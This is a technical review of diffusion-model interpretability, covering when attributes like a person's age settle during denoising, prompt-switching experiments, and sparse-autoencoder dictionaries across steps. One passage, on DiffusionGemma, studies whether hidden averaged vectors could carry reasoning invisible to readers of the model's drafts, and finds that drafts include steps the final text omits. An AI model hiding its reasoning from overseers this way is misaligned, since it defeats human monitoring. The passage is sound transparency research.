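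FLUX.1[dev] showed nearly the same shift, with the image stream's share rising from 22.1% to 93.9%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the share rose from 8.5% to only 63.9% at a comparable noise level, so that model seems to rely on the prompt for longer. Its graphs predicted the effects of removing features less well, with a median rank correlation of 0.57, against 0.64 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.69 for image features in the original model.

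### Tracing an old face

To explain the old person, a researcher would build a graph for an active image feature, such as one for wrinkled skin, at the first denoising step. The largest contributions might come from text features that respond to "person" or "photo" but are also active in prompts about the elderly. This would parallel the red stop sign, and a researcher could test it by suppressing those features. If most of the contribution came from the noisy picture instead, the starting noise would be the better explanation. The graph could show which positions in the noise mattered, but not why they favoured wrinkles.

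At a later step, the graph would treat the half-formed face as an input and not explain where it came from. It would also show which words the wrinkled patch drew information from, but not why the model attended to them, because the attention weights are fixed. Each graph covers one feature in one block at one step, whereas an old face involves many. Graphs for ten features at all four steps would take about 27 hours on one H100, and they would not cover what the remaining 41 blocks do with those features before the face appears.

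## When in the denoising process an attribute is decided

Explaining how a half-formed face came to look old requires following the whole denoising trajectory. A circuit graph does not answer this question. Denoising starts with pure noise, which shows no one, and ends with a picture of an old person, so the person's age must have been decided somewhere in between, and examining one layer at one step does not show when.

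If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, "settled" can be defined exactly by completing the image many times from the same x_t. A person's age, for example, is settled at step t if nearly all the completions agree on whether the person is old. This test doesn't work with a deterministic sampler, because every completion is identical. How easily one can tell the age from x_t still changes along the trajectory, however. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), which studies deterministic samplers, therefore distinguishes between when an attribute becomes statistically determined across many runs and when it can be read from a single run.

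### Two possible images

The simplest case has only two equally common images, each a single number, +m for "old" and −m for "young". By the noising formula, x_t is Gaussian with variance 1 − ᾱ_t and mean +√(ᾱ_t) · m for "old" or −√(ᾱ_t) · m for "young". We want the probability of "old" given x_t.

1. Because both images are equally common, the log-odds of "old" are the logarithm of the ratio of the two Gaussian densities: [(x_t + √(ᾱ_t)·m)² − (x_t − √(ᾱ_t)·m)²] / (2(1 − ᾱ_t)).
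2. Expanding the squares leaves 2·√(ᾱ_t)·m·x_t / (1 − ᾱ_t).
3. At the average state for "old", x_t = √(ᾱ_t)·m, the log-odds are L = 2·ᾱ_t·m² / (1 − ᾱ_t), and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

| ᾱ_t | Approximate step on the schedule of Ho and colleagues | Probability of "old", m = 1 | Probability of "old", m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 674 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 475 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 259 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
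| 0.9 | 98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The table's rows follow the denoising process from top to bottom. The probability reaches 0.88 when ᾱ_t = 1/(1 + m²), so attributes that separate images more strongly are decided earlier. Individual runs vary around this average. At ᾱ_t = 0.1 with m = 1, 37% of noised "old" images have x_t below zero and look more like "young" images.

These probabilities describe the sampler's behavior as well as an observer's best guess. Khilar explains in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) that if a perfectly trained model completes the same noisy image x_t many times with fresh noise, each class appears with exactly its probability given x_t under the training data.

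For two full-sized images, m is half the distance between them, so it depends on both how many pixel values differ and by how much. Suppose evening light shifts 10,000 values by 0.03 from the midpoint, and glasses shift 100 values by 0.1. Then m = √(10,000 · 0.03²) = 3 for the light and √(100 · 0.1²) = 1 for the glasses. The light is decided first, even though it changes each value less, because it changes many more values.

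### From one outcome to two

Physicists describe the same process as a phase transition. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, treat x_t as a particle that moves through a landscape while noise pushes it around. For images at +1 and −1, the landscape has a single valley at x = 0 while ᾱ_t is below √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, and the particle slides back to the middle after every push. Above that value, the middle becomes a ridge with a valley on each side. For images at +m and −m, their formula gives a threshold of √(1 + m⁴) − m², which is 0.055 for m = 3. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the valley splits at about step 533 for m = 3 and step 293 for m = 1.

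Raya and Ambrogioni conclude that the outcome depends almost entirely on the noise around the split, because the effects of earlier noise die out and later noise only moves the particle within its valley. This can only apply to samplers that keep adding noise. The outcome is still not certain at the split. For m = 1, the average "old" state at that moment has a 20% chance of ending as "young".

Trained models appear to have such a transition too. Raya and Ambrogioni started denoising from fresh Gaussian noise at a later step than usual. On several image datasets, the FID stayed roughly constant as the start moved later, then worsened sharply past a certain step. Skipping the early steps also helped fast samplers, which could then use their few steps where they affect the result. With five deterministic steps on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a late start improved the FID from 44.61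 to 26.36.

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, use only the training data to predict the transition. They compute Λ, the variance of the data along their main principal component, and expect the main classes to separate when ᾱ_t ≈ 1/Λ. For two images at ±m, Λ is m², so the rule gives 0.11 for m = 3, close to the value at which the table reaches 0.88. To test the rule, they denoised two copies of a noisy state with independent noise and used a classifier to check whether the resulting images belonged to the same class. In models trained on two classes each, agreement rose from 50% at high noise to 100% as the noise fell. The curves for five datasets looked very similar after they rescaled time by the predicted value.

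The settling time also depends on the picture's size, so one can't quote it without giving the size. In their data on pandas and seashores, Λ was 3.05 at 16 by 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 by 32 pixels, where there are four times as many values. This moved the predicted transition from ᾱ_t = 0.33 to 0.08. The choice between panda and seashore settles at a higher noise level in the larger picture because more pixels carry evidence about it.

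### Coarse choices before fine ones

A picture involves many choices, which are often nested, such as a person, then an old person, then an old person with glasses. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, study nested groups by noising a finished picture for a time t and then denoising it. In their noising process, the distance D between two groups shrinks to D·e^(−t) while the noise grows towards size 1. The groups blur together when D·e^(−t) is about 1, which happens at t ≈ ln D.

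One of Li and Chen's examples has four clusters on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. The clusters in each pair are 200 apart, and the two pairs are 29,800 apart. Leaving constants aside, noise added to a point from the second cluster hides which cluster in the pair it came from at about time ln 200 = 5.3, and which pair it came from at about ln 29,800 = 10.3. Denoising from a time between these returns a point from the original pair, but from a random cluster within it. Li and Chen prove that such windows exist for mixtures of well-separated groups, but the window their formula guarantees here is much narrower, running from about 7.6 to 8.2 with an error parameter of 0.1. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) later dropped the assumptions about the shape of the groups and extended the theory to language models.

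Li and Chen also ran the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used CLIP to judge the results. They generated 250 pictures of cars in 500 steps, then noised each one to a chosen step and denoised it again. The share of pictures that kept their original background fell by 25% between steps 480 and 490. The share that kept the car's size fell by 15% between steps 470 and 490, and the share that kept its colour fell more gradually, between steps 450 and 470. Since generation runs from high steps to low ones, background and size seem to settle before colour.

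Their second test is closer to the example of the old person. In 200 portraits of a laboratory technician, made from a prompt that doesn't mention gender, agreement on gender fell from over 80% to roughly 50% between steps 80 and 84 of 100. Gender therefore settled within the first fifth of the run. Age may settle less abruptly. Li and Chen note that their theorems require clearly separated groups and do not cover attributes that vary by degree, such as colour or height. A model could exclude children early but leave the choice between 55 and 65 open for much longer, so "old" would not settle at any single step.

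Khilar measured most directly when an image's class is settled, by restarting unfinished images. Using EDM, an Nvidia model that generates CIFAR-10 images without a prompt, Khilar paused 320 runs at 12 noise levels each and completed every paused state 12 times, for a total of 46,080 completions. A class counted as settled at a noise level if at least 11 of the 12 completions from that level, and from every lower level, matched the run's own outcome. The choice between vehicle and animal settled at about twice the noise level of the choice among particular animals, or 1.75 to 2.5 times depending on how strict the criterion was.

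Khilar then compared the model's timing with the timing the training data imply. EDM matched the data except that it drew some classes too often and others too rarely. After Khilar reweighted the data to the model's class proportions, the two agreed as closely as two halves of the data agree with each other. Part of the imbalance came from the sampler, since a coarse 256-step sampler roughly doubled it with the same network. An older model had a separate fault and settled about 20% too late. So if a text-to-image model draws too many old people, its timing may still be normal, and the sampler may be partly responsible for the wrong proportions. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on a large text-to-image model, where guidance also changes the probabilities.

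### Measuring when information enters

Counting completions requires a classifier and a list of classes. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, replace the counts with denoising errors, which also works for features such as outlines. Let γ = ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t) be the signal-to-noise ratio. Let m_∅(γ) be the smallest average squared error that any denoiser can achieve from the noisy image alone, and m_Y(γ) the smallest error for a denoiser that also knows the feature Y. The rate at which the noisy image gains information about Y, as γ grows, is

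D_Y(γ) = ½ · [m_∅(γ) − m_Y(γ)]

If the noisy image already shows that the person is old, giving the denoiser that information doesn't reduce its error, and the rate is zero. Because γ covers many orders of magnitude, Pan and colleagues plot γ·D_Y(γ) against the logarithm of γ. This curve stays low in very heavy noise, where γ is small, and peaks where the feature is emerging.

For the two images at ±m, the feature determines the image, so m_Y is zero. If p is the probability of "old" given x_t, the remaining error is 4p(1 − p)m², averaged over noisy states. This error is m² while p is 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The area under the curve is always ln 2, or one bit, because the feature has two equally likely values. Raising m from 1 to 3 shifts the curve by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 towards the noisy end without changing its shape.

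Features of real pictures overlap. For example, an outline of a dog also reveals that the picture shows a dog. Pan and colleagues therefore added features one at a time, first an object's class, then a mask of the area it covers, then its detailed edges, and measured what each contributed beyond the previous ones. They fine-tuned denoisers for each stage on photographs from 485 ImageNet classes in four representations: pixels, the autoencoder space used with Stable Diffusion, a similar space aligned with a vision network, and RAE, a space built directly from the features of a vision network.

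The order depended on the representation. In pixels, the mask's curve peaked at a higher noise level than the class's, so the model determined the object's location before its class. Only RAE gave a clean sequence of class, mask and edges, with peaks at log γ of −3.75, −2.75 and −1.75 (ᾱ_t of about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.15). The order stayed the same when Pan and colleagues added the mask before the class, which moved the class peak to −4.00 and the mask peak to −3.25.

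Diffusion models tend to settle first whatever accounts for the largest differences in the space where they add noise. This is a better generalisation than the common claim that they settle meaning first and details later. In pixels, the largest differences come from broad areas of light and dark. On CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues found that low spatial frequencies, which carry these broad areas, emerged before high ones.

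Applying the method to age would require one denoiser that is given each person's age and one that is not. The resulting profile would be an average over the data, and Pan and colleagues warn that it may not describe every image. Trained denoisers also only approximate the smallest possible errors, and different ways of training them can lead to different conclusions.

### Changing the prompt partway

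None of these methods uses the prompt to intervene. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, do, and age is their leading example. Their method, Prompt-Conditioned Intervention (PCI), works like this:

1. Start generating with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person".
2. At a chosen step, switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" and finish the picture from the current noisy state.
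3. Ask a vision-language model whether the person in the picture is old.
4. Repeat with 100 starting noises, and for every possible switching step.

A curve of "concept insertion success" plots the share of pictures that show the concept against the switching step. Switching early nearly always inserts the concept, while switching very late hardly changes the picture. Sammani and colleagues computed these curves for about 800 descriptions, which place each concept in eight contexts. They tested five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-alpha, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. The last two are rectified-flow models, which learn to move in nearly straight lines from noise to image.

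The values τ₅₀ and τ₇₀ summarise a curve by giving the latest switching points at which success still reaches 50% and 70%. τ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture, so a larger τ means earlier in generation. If a concept has τ₅₀ = 0.8, attempts to insert it after that early point succeed less than half the time.

Scene-wide properties such as style, weather, season and time of day had the largest values and the steepest curves. Age and gender came in the middle. Ethnicity remained insertable for longer than other demographic attributes in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL. Among the properties of people, accessories such as glasses usually stayed open longest:

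| Model | τ₅₀ for accessories | τ₇₀ for accessories | Share of the run completed at τ₅₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.41 | 0.53 | 59% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 47% |

In Stable Diffusion XL, adding an accessory to the prompt still worked half the time when 59% of the denoising run was over. For physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the success rate had already fallen to 50% after 31% of the run (τ₅₀ = 0.69).

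The order broadly fits the two-image calculation, since weather changes most of the picture and glasses change little of it. Sammani and colleagues place colour among the early properties, whereas Li and Chen found that a car's colour settled after its size and background. These results are hard to compare because Sammani and colleagues inserted a named colour for a table, while Li and Chen compared how bright or pale a car was before and after noising.

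The two rectified-flow models generally lost their flexibility earlier and more abruptly than the diffusion models. Part of this difference may arise because Sammani and colleagues align the models by step number, not by noise level. A flow model that mixes image and noise linearly has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 at τ = 0.5, while a diffusion model on Ho and colleagues' schedule has a ratio of only 0.085 at the halfway step. Schedules differ between models, but if a flow model's state is cleaner than a diffusion model's at the same τ, its attributes will settle at a larger τ even if they settle at the same noise level.

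Context also shifted the curves. In Stable Diffusion XL, a baby could be inserted later at a playground than at a bus stop, while a teenager could be inserted later at the bus stop. Hospital scrubs could be inserted later in a hospital than in a street. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, worked only if the switch came early. But when averaged over all the age groups, the curves for different contexts were close together.

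Sammani and colleagues tested whether the curves depend on the wording of the prompt or on the judge. The general pattern was the same across five paraphrases of the base prompt and, for pictures of animals, across four vision-language models used as judges, though these models could share errors. They also used the curves to edit images, switching the prompt at a point where success is between 50% and 70%. Over 1,760 edits, switching at τ₅₀ preserved more of the original picture than two established editing methods and matched the new prompt better, as measured by CLIP.

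### What a successful switch means

Switching the prompt partway through denoising shows how late a new prompt can still impose an attribute, but not when the attribute would have settled without the switch. These two times can be far apart because the new prompt adds information.

The gap can be calculated in the two-image case. If the images are not equally common, the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies is added to the log-odds. An average "young" state with m = 1 and ᾱ_t = 0.5 has log-odds of −2 for "old", so 12% of completions will be old if the prompt stays the same. Switching to a prompt under which "old" is 50 times as common as "young" adds ln 50 ≈ 3.9, which raises the log-odds to 1.9 and the share of old completions to 87%. The switch remains more likely than not to succeed until ᾱ_t reaches 0.66, at about step 199 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. At that point, only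 2% of completions would be old without the new prompt.

Results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 are consistent with a gap between when an attribute settles and when it can no longer be changed. Li and Chen found that when the prompt didn't mention gender, the gender in the image settled with about 80% of the noise schedule remaining. Sammani and colleagues could still insert a gender around the middle of the schedule. The two studies used different prompts and procedures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

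Sammani and colleagues also started with the concept in the prompt and removed it partway through denoising. Removal generally stopped working considerably earlier than insertion did. They suggest that the concept prompt primes the model from the first steps. Another likely reason is that "a person" doesn't steer the state away from an old face in the way that "an old person" steers it away from a young one, so the neutral prompt does little to reverse a state that already leans towards an old face.

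A more basic problem is that this experiment would exclude the person in our example, who came out old although no one asked for an old person. Before measuring a curve, Sammani and colleagues discard every starting noise that already produces the concept under the base prompt. If too few remain, they also steer the model away from the concept while it uses the base prompt. This makes sense for measuring insertion, but it leaves out concepts that appear without being requested.

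One can find out when that person's age settled by keeping the prompt fixed, saving the noisy states, and completing each of them many times. At Khilar's density, this takes 144 completions for one picture. One could then look for the responsible features around the step where the completions start to agree, for example with dictionaries that follow activations from step to step. With a deterministic sampler, one can add noise to the finished picture and denoise it, as Li and Chen do. They expect this to give somewhat different thresholds because the added noise can change the attribute.

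### Reading the drafts of a text model

Diffusion models can also generate text, and their intermediate states then consist partly of words. Some of the theory still applies. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same phases as Biroli and colleagues in a simple model with discrete data. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) gives an algorithm for locating a critical window from the denoiser's outputs.

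*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied the text model LLaDA and found that numbers stabilised first, after 3.4 steps on average, followed by nouns and verbs, and then function words and punctuation, after almost 5. Tokens (words or pieces of words) that stabilised early were not always correct. In one run, 62% of those that stabilised at the first step were correct, compared with 31% of those that stabilised at steps 5 to 9.

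*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such drafts. DiffusionGemma is a Google DeepMind model that writes text in blocks of 256 tokens. It starts from random tokens, and at each step it computes probabilities for every position at once, keeps the tokens predicted with high confidence and randomises the rest. For each position, it also passes the next step an average of the vectors of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A person can read the tokens but not these averaged vectors.

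The vectors matter because they could carry reasoning that nobody sees. Engels and colleagues measure this risk by the longest chain of computation between two readable states. Compared with Gemma 4, the ordinary language model from which DiffusionGemma derives, the chain is up to 28.6 times as long if the vectors are treated as unreadable and 1.1 times as long if they are readable.

Engels and colleagues rebuilt each vector from only a few tokens. Keeping the eight most probable tokens, or only those with a probability above 0.03, preserved performance on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the surviving tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. With the 0.03 threshold, even at the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token in the final text at the same position or within ten positions of it. So the drafts are mostly guesses about the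 final text. With the eight-token rule, many tokens were unrelated to the final text. They may be noise, but Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

A noisy image is harder to read in this way. The natural choice of draft is the predicted clean image, which for a well-trained denoiser is the average of all the images that could still emerge. In the two-image case, this average equals m·(2p − 1). At p = 0.56 that is 0.12·m, which looks like neither image. For faces, the average would be a blur of old and young features, and a viewer could not tell an undecided state from one heading for a middle-aged person. A text draft can show both alternatives with their odds, such as "old" at 56% and "young" at 44%.

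Text drafts have a related weakness: they give probabilities for each position separately, so they don't show which tokens belong together. When DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, it at one point gave similar probabilities to a one-digit and a two-digit answer. The draft contained two versions of the rest of the sentence, one shifted by a position, and Engels and colleagues had to work out which tokens belonged to which version. So far they have seen such overlapping versions only for spacing, not for answers with different meanings.

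The same example shows why a confident draft may not be final. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 the leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps the model filled in the reasoning, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence. In other cases the model kept a wrong early answer, often because correcting it would have meant shifting all the words after it.

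Drafts can also contain steps that the finished text omits. Engels and colleagues asked for a sequence in which each number is computed from earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3 first, used it to compute the later numbers, and replaced it with "Gold" once those numbers were stable, so a digit needed for the result appeared only in the drafts. In some runs the replacement failed, and "Gold" remained the second or third most probable token.

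## Following internal features across denoising steps

A half-finished picture has no readable words, unlike a half-finished text from DiffusionGemma, so researchers who want an early sign that a person will look old examine the denoiser's activations. A sparse autoencoder can list the features active at any one step, but the activations change at every step. At the fifth of 50 steps, one feature might be active where a face will appear, and at the fortieth, a different feature might be active on that face's wrinkles. These could be one concept at two stages or two separate concepts.

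Features at two denoising steps might count as the same because they share a vector, a name or an effect on the picture, and these tests can disagree. A vector that adds wrinkles at the fortieth step may do nothing recognisable at the fifth, and two features with unrelated vectors may both be called "old". Kwon and colleagues reported that their smile vectors were roughly the same at all steps, but the directions that Park and colleagues found were less stable in a model that generates more varied pictures. Anyone training a dictionary of features has to choose a test in advance, because the dictionary's design determines which features can count as the same.

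### A separate dictionary for each step

The most cautious design makes no assumptions about which features persist across steps. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 deterministic steps and recorded the activations of three U-Net blocks at the first, middle and last step. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each block and step, on pictures from 200,000 prompts. Each autoencoder has a dictionary of 5,120 features, and the training does not link features at one step to features at another.

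Tinaz and colleagues match features across denoising steps by comparing the object names assigned to them. They generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and used image-recognition models to name and outline the objects in them. A feature receives an object's name if the area where it is active overlaps the object's outlined area by more than 0.5 (shared area divided by combined area). They then turn each feature's names into vectors with Word2Vec and average them. A feature's match at another step is the feature with the most similar average vector.

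The names can also be used to predict the layout of the finished picture. At each location, the method looks up the names of the most active features and marks the location as "church" if their word vector is close enough to the one for "church". At the first step, the predicted clean image shows no trace of the scene, but the areas predicted from the bottleneck already overlapped the objects in the finished pictures by about 0.26 on average across 5,000 new prompts.

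If the predicted area and the object are equally large, an overlap of 0.26 means that they share about 41% of their area. Marking the whole picture would also score 0.26 for an object that fills 26% of it, so the result is weaker than it sounds. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt already fix the layout, but it is interesting that half a pass through the network makes some of this information readable. By the middle step the predictions had stopped improving much, partly because the automatic outlines used as the standard were often worse than the predictions.

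Interventions give better evidence. To move an object into one quarter of the picture, Tinaz and colleagues added the vectors of its features there and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added the vector of a single feature at every location, using features for cartoons, beaches and paintings. They made each edit at the bottleneck during only one stage of the run. In the table, a style edit counts as a success if it increases the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's names by any amount. LPIPS measures how different the edited picture looks from the original.

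| Stage of the run | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit succeeds | Average gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40% | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Next 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

An object would land in the right quarter 25% of the time by chance, so only the early edits clearly moved objects. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the target style. Middle edits changed the style but not the layout, and late edits changed only fine texture. The 78% success rate for late edits is high only because any rise in similarity counts as a success.

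However, Tinaz and colleagues used different edit strengths at each stage to move objects, with 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. They suspect that early edits need such high strength because skip connections, and the run without the prompt in classifier-free guidance, carry information around the edited block. The experiment therefore shows that strong edits can move objects early. It is weaker evidence that objects cannot be moved later, although the middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures, and one of them turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the book.

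The results for style also seem to conflict with those of Sammani and colleagues, who found that style was among the first properties that changing the prompt could no longer impose. But the two experiments used different interventions and different measures of success. Adding a feature vector at every location may impose a cartoon look at a step where a new prompt no longer can, and a slight gain in CLIP similarity is easier to achieve than a judge's verdict that the picture shows the style.

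Matching by name also has problems. It treats the "cartoon" features at different steps as one concept, although adding one early changes the composition and adding one midway changes the style. Early features are also broader. In one picture, the predicted area for "church" covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the last, presumably because these now had their own features. Across the dictionaries, the average similarity between the word vectors of two features fell from 0.43 at the first step to 0.34 at the last. An early feature may therefore correspond to several later ones and match none of them exactly. And since the names come from objects, a feature for "old" would probably get a label such as "man" or "face".

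The three dictionaries were trained separately, but the cartoon feature was number 1722 of 5,120 in each. This is unlikely to be chance and suggests that the dictionaries have more in common than separate training implies, possibly because the training runs started from the same random weights.

### Telling one dictionary the step

If a single dictionary serves all steps, matching is unnecessary, because a feature at two steps is the same if it is the same entry. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained one such dictionary for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer. Activations at noisy and nearly clean steps have different distributions, so the method first adjusts them:

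x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift

The scale and shift each have one number per coordinate and depend on the denoising step. Diffusion transformers condition their own layers on the step in the same way, and Huang and colleagues start training from PixArt-α's values.

This design assumes that a concept keeps the same direction across steps, apart from a rescaling of the coordinates. If "old" adds (0.2, 0) to an activation early and (1, 0) late, multiplying the early activation by 5 makes the two additions identical. If it adds (1, 0) early and (0, 1) late, no rescaling can turn one into the other, and the shift doesn't help because it is the same for old and young people, so the dictionary would need two entries for "old".

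Training also penalises differences between neighbouring steps. If the features turn out to be stable over time, that is partly because training rewarded stability.

The adjustment modestly improved reconstruction. On new images, squared error fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions rose from 0.935 to 0.944. When Huang and colleagues trained on a random sixteenth of the positions in each image, the similarity was 0.962 without the adjustment and 0.964 with it. An ordinary dictionary can apparently represent most of the change between steps, though these figures don't show whether it does so by reusing entries or by using different ones for different steps.

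In one example, raising the activations of selected features by increasing amounts made a boy in a picture look gradually older. Huang and colleagues also saw the features change abruptly at the step where contours form, despite the penalty on change. This fits the evidence that large structures settle first.

### Sharing a dictionary across blocks as well

A concept can also move through the network. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary of 10,240 features for four U-Net blocks and all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion XL. A small learned correction for each block brings its activations into a common form, and each step adds a learned amount to every feature's score. An extra training term pulls the other blocks' average feature activations towards those of the bottleneck.

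With 20 active features per location, the dictionary left 40% of the variance unexplained. Four separate dictionaries like those Surkov and colleagues trained left 49% unexplained, but Lei and Yao evaluated those on one-step generation, so the two figures come from different activations. The difference in size is clearer, since the single dictionary has 28.1 million parameters and the four separate ones have 104.9 million in total.

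A shared dictionary lets researchers compare the features that represent a concept across denoising steps, and these features often change. Lei and Yao compared a concept's five most representative features in the earliest of the four blocks with the top five at the first step. Over 340 cases, the average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising, and overlap also declined in the other blocks. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, features in the early block activated first and then faded, while features in a late block became active. The share of a concept's activation generally moved from the early block towards the bottleneck and the late block.

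A horse in the finished picture corresponds to different dictionary features at different denoising steps. Some of this change may come from the design, since the learned amount added at each step can push a feature into or out of the top 20. But the features that correspond to a concept can still change between steps, even in a dictionary built to make features comparable.

The reverse is also true, because one entry can have different effects at different steps. Lei and Yao derive this from the chain of computation that follows the edited block. Let D be a feature's vector, σ the typical scale of the block's activations, and J the Jacobian of the noise estimate with respect to the block's output. Adding a small amount of the feature changes the direction in which denoising moves the picture by an amount proportional to

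κ_t · σ · J · D

where κ_t depends on the noise schedule. Only D is fixed. J depends on the block, the step, the prompt and the current state. In an invented example, the rest of the network might turn D into changes of 3 in the shape of the head and 0.1 in wrinkles at an early step, and changes of 0.1 and 2 at a late one. The later steps then alter the effect further before it reaches the finished picture. Two steps can share a dictionary entry called "old" without sharing a way of making someone look old.

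The features selected for a concept also depend on the starting noise. Lei and Yao chose the ten most relevant features for each of eight kinds of object, then repeated the selection with different noise. The two sets overlapped by 0.525 on average, or about seven of the ten features. The overlap was 0.737 for the one-step dictionaries. Lei and Yao suggest that random differences accumulate over 50 steps, so they average over several noise samples.

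### What remains after a concept is erased

Lei and Yao tested the dictionary mainly by erasing concepts. They compared activations for prompts with and without the concept, chose ten features per block that stood out, and subtracted them during generation. They skipped features active more than 90% of the time because these were too general. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector flagged 59 of the original pictures and one of the edited ones, in which a foot was still visible. The method also suppressed most of the 16 objects and other general concepts they tried.

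When Lei and Yao erased a horse or a motorcycle, a person sometimes appeared in its place, with the shape or position of the missing object. When they erased a green truck, the green stayed in the background where the truck had been. They illustrate these effects with example pictures, so it is unclear how common the effects are.

They attribute the inherited shape to the layout settling early. This can't be the whole reason if the subtraction acts from the first step, before the layout has settled. The chosen features probably encoded the category "horse", while other features, shared by prompts with and without a horse, encoded the size and position of a main subject. The green truck supports this, since its colour evidently did not depend on the features for "truck".

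A feature can also belong to several concepts. Feature 6223 was among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses, and it was active on the animal's body each time. Suppressing it to remove a horse can therefore affect dogs too. Artistic styles were harder to erase than objects. Using 50 features per block, rather than ten, weakened styles such as cyberpunk and Monet but did not fully remove them. The rule against very common features also excluded some features needed for a style, because a style is active all over the picture.

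Erasing "old" from our picture could have similar results. The face might become younger while the white hair stays, or a different kind of person might appear in the same pose. Either result would show that the erased features were only some of the things that made the person look old.

### One entry for a whole trajectory

The remaining option is to train the dictionary on trajectories. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six steps of a 50-step run. For each location, they joined the six vectors of 1,280 numbers end to end into one vector of 7,680 numbers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these longer vectors, so each feature it learns describes a pattern across the six steps.

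Trained directly on these vectors, however, the autoencoder spends most of its features on what simply persists. Copying the previous activation already explains 57% of the variance of the later ones, and a fitted linear prediction explains 67%. Yeung and colleagues therefore keep the first activation and replace each later one by its residual, the part that the linear prediction misses:

r_i = a_i − (W_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

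Here a_i is the activation at moment i, and W_i and b_i come from a regression on the training images. The method is called ReSAE.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the activation is a single number, with W = 0.9 and b = 0 throughout. Glasses appear at the third of the six moments and add 1 to the activation. The raw activations are then (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73), and the residuals are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A dictionary of raw trajectories has to learn the whole tail, but a dictionary of residuals needs only the entry point, because running the prediction forwards recovers the tail.

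Yeung and colleagues prove that the change is equivalent to training on raw activations with a different measure of error. In the example, if a reconstruction is too low by 1 at all six moments, its raw squared error is 6. Its residuals are off by 1 at the first moment and by 0.1 at each of the other five, so its squared error in the residuals is only 1.05. If the reconstruction is wrong by 1 at the fourth moment only, the raw squared error is 1 and the residual squared error is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. Compared with training on raw error, ReSAE therefore gives less weight to errors that persist and more to errors about when something changes.

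ReSAE explained 31% of the variance of the residuals, compared with 18% for the same kind of dictionary trained on raw trajectories. It explained less of the variance of the raw activations, 47% compared with 58%. Its features were also more concentrated in time. For 64% of them, at least three fifths of their activity fell on a single transition between moments, compared with 4% in the raw dictionary. This measure favours ReSAE because it uses the same linear prediction as ReSAE's training. Measured by plain differences between moments, the shares were 59% and 37%.

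Yeung and colleagues tested whether the features reflect real events by switching the prompt during generation, as Sammani and colleagues do, and checking whether the features indicate when the switch happened. For 290 pairs of prompts, they switched at one of four steps and compared the feature activations with those of the unswitched run. They then used a linear classifier to identify the step, a task with a chance accuracy of 25%.

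| Design of the dictionary | Can follow a feature across steps | Step identified, all features | Step identified, five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per trajectory, residuals (ReSAE) | Yes | 45% | 40% |
| One entry per trajectory, raw activations | Yes | 31% | 33% |
| Separate dictionary per step, residuals | No | 63% | 42% |
| One dictionary shared by all steps | Yes | 35% | 32% |

Separate dictionaries did best with all features because each feature belongs to one step, so the step can be identified from which features change. The size of the change also helps identify the step, since an earlier switch alters more. After Yeung and colleagues removed the size, ReSAE reached 54% and the raw trajectory dictionary fell to 27%. They also tried a method without a classifier, which takes the five features that changed most and estimates the step from when those features usually act.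 It found the right step in 60% of cases with ReSAE and 25% with the raw dictionary.

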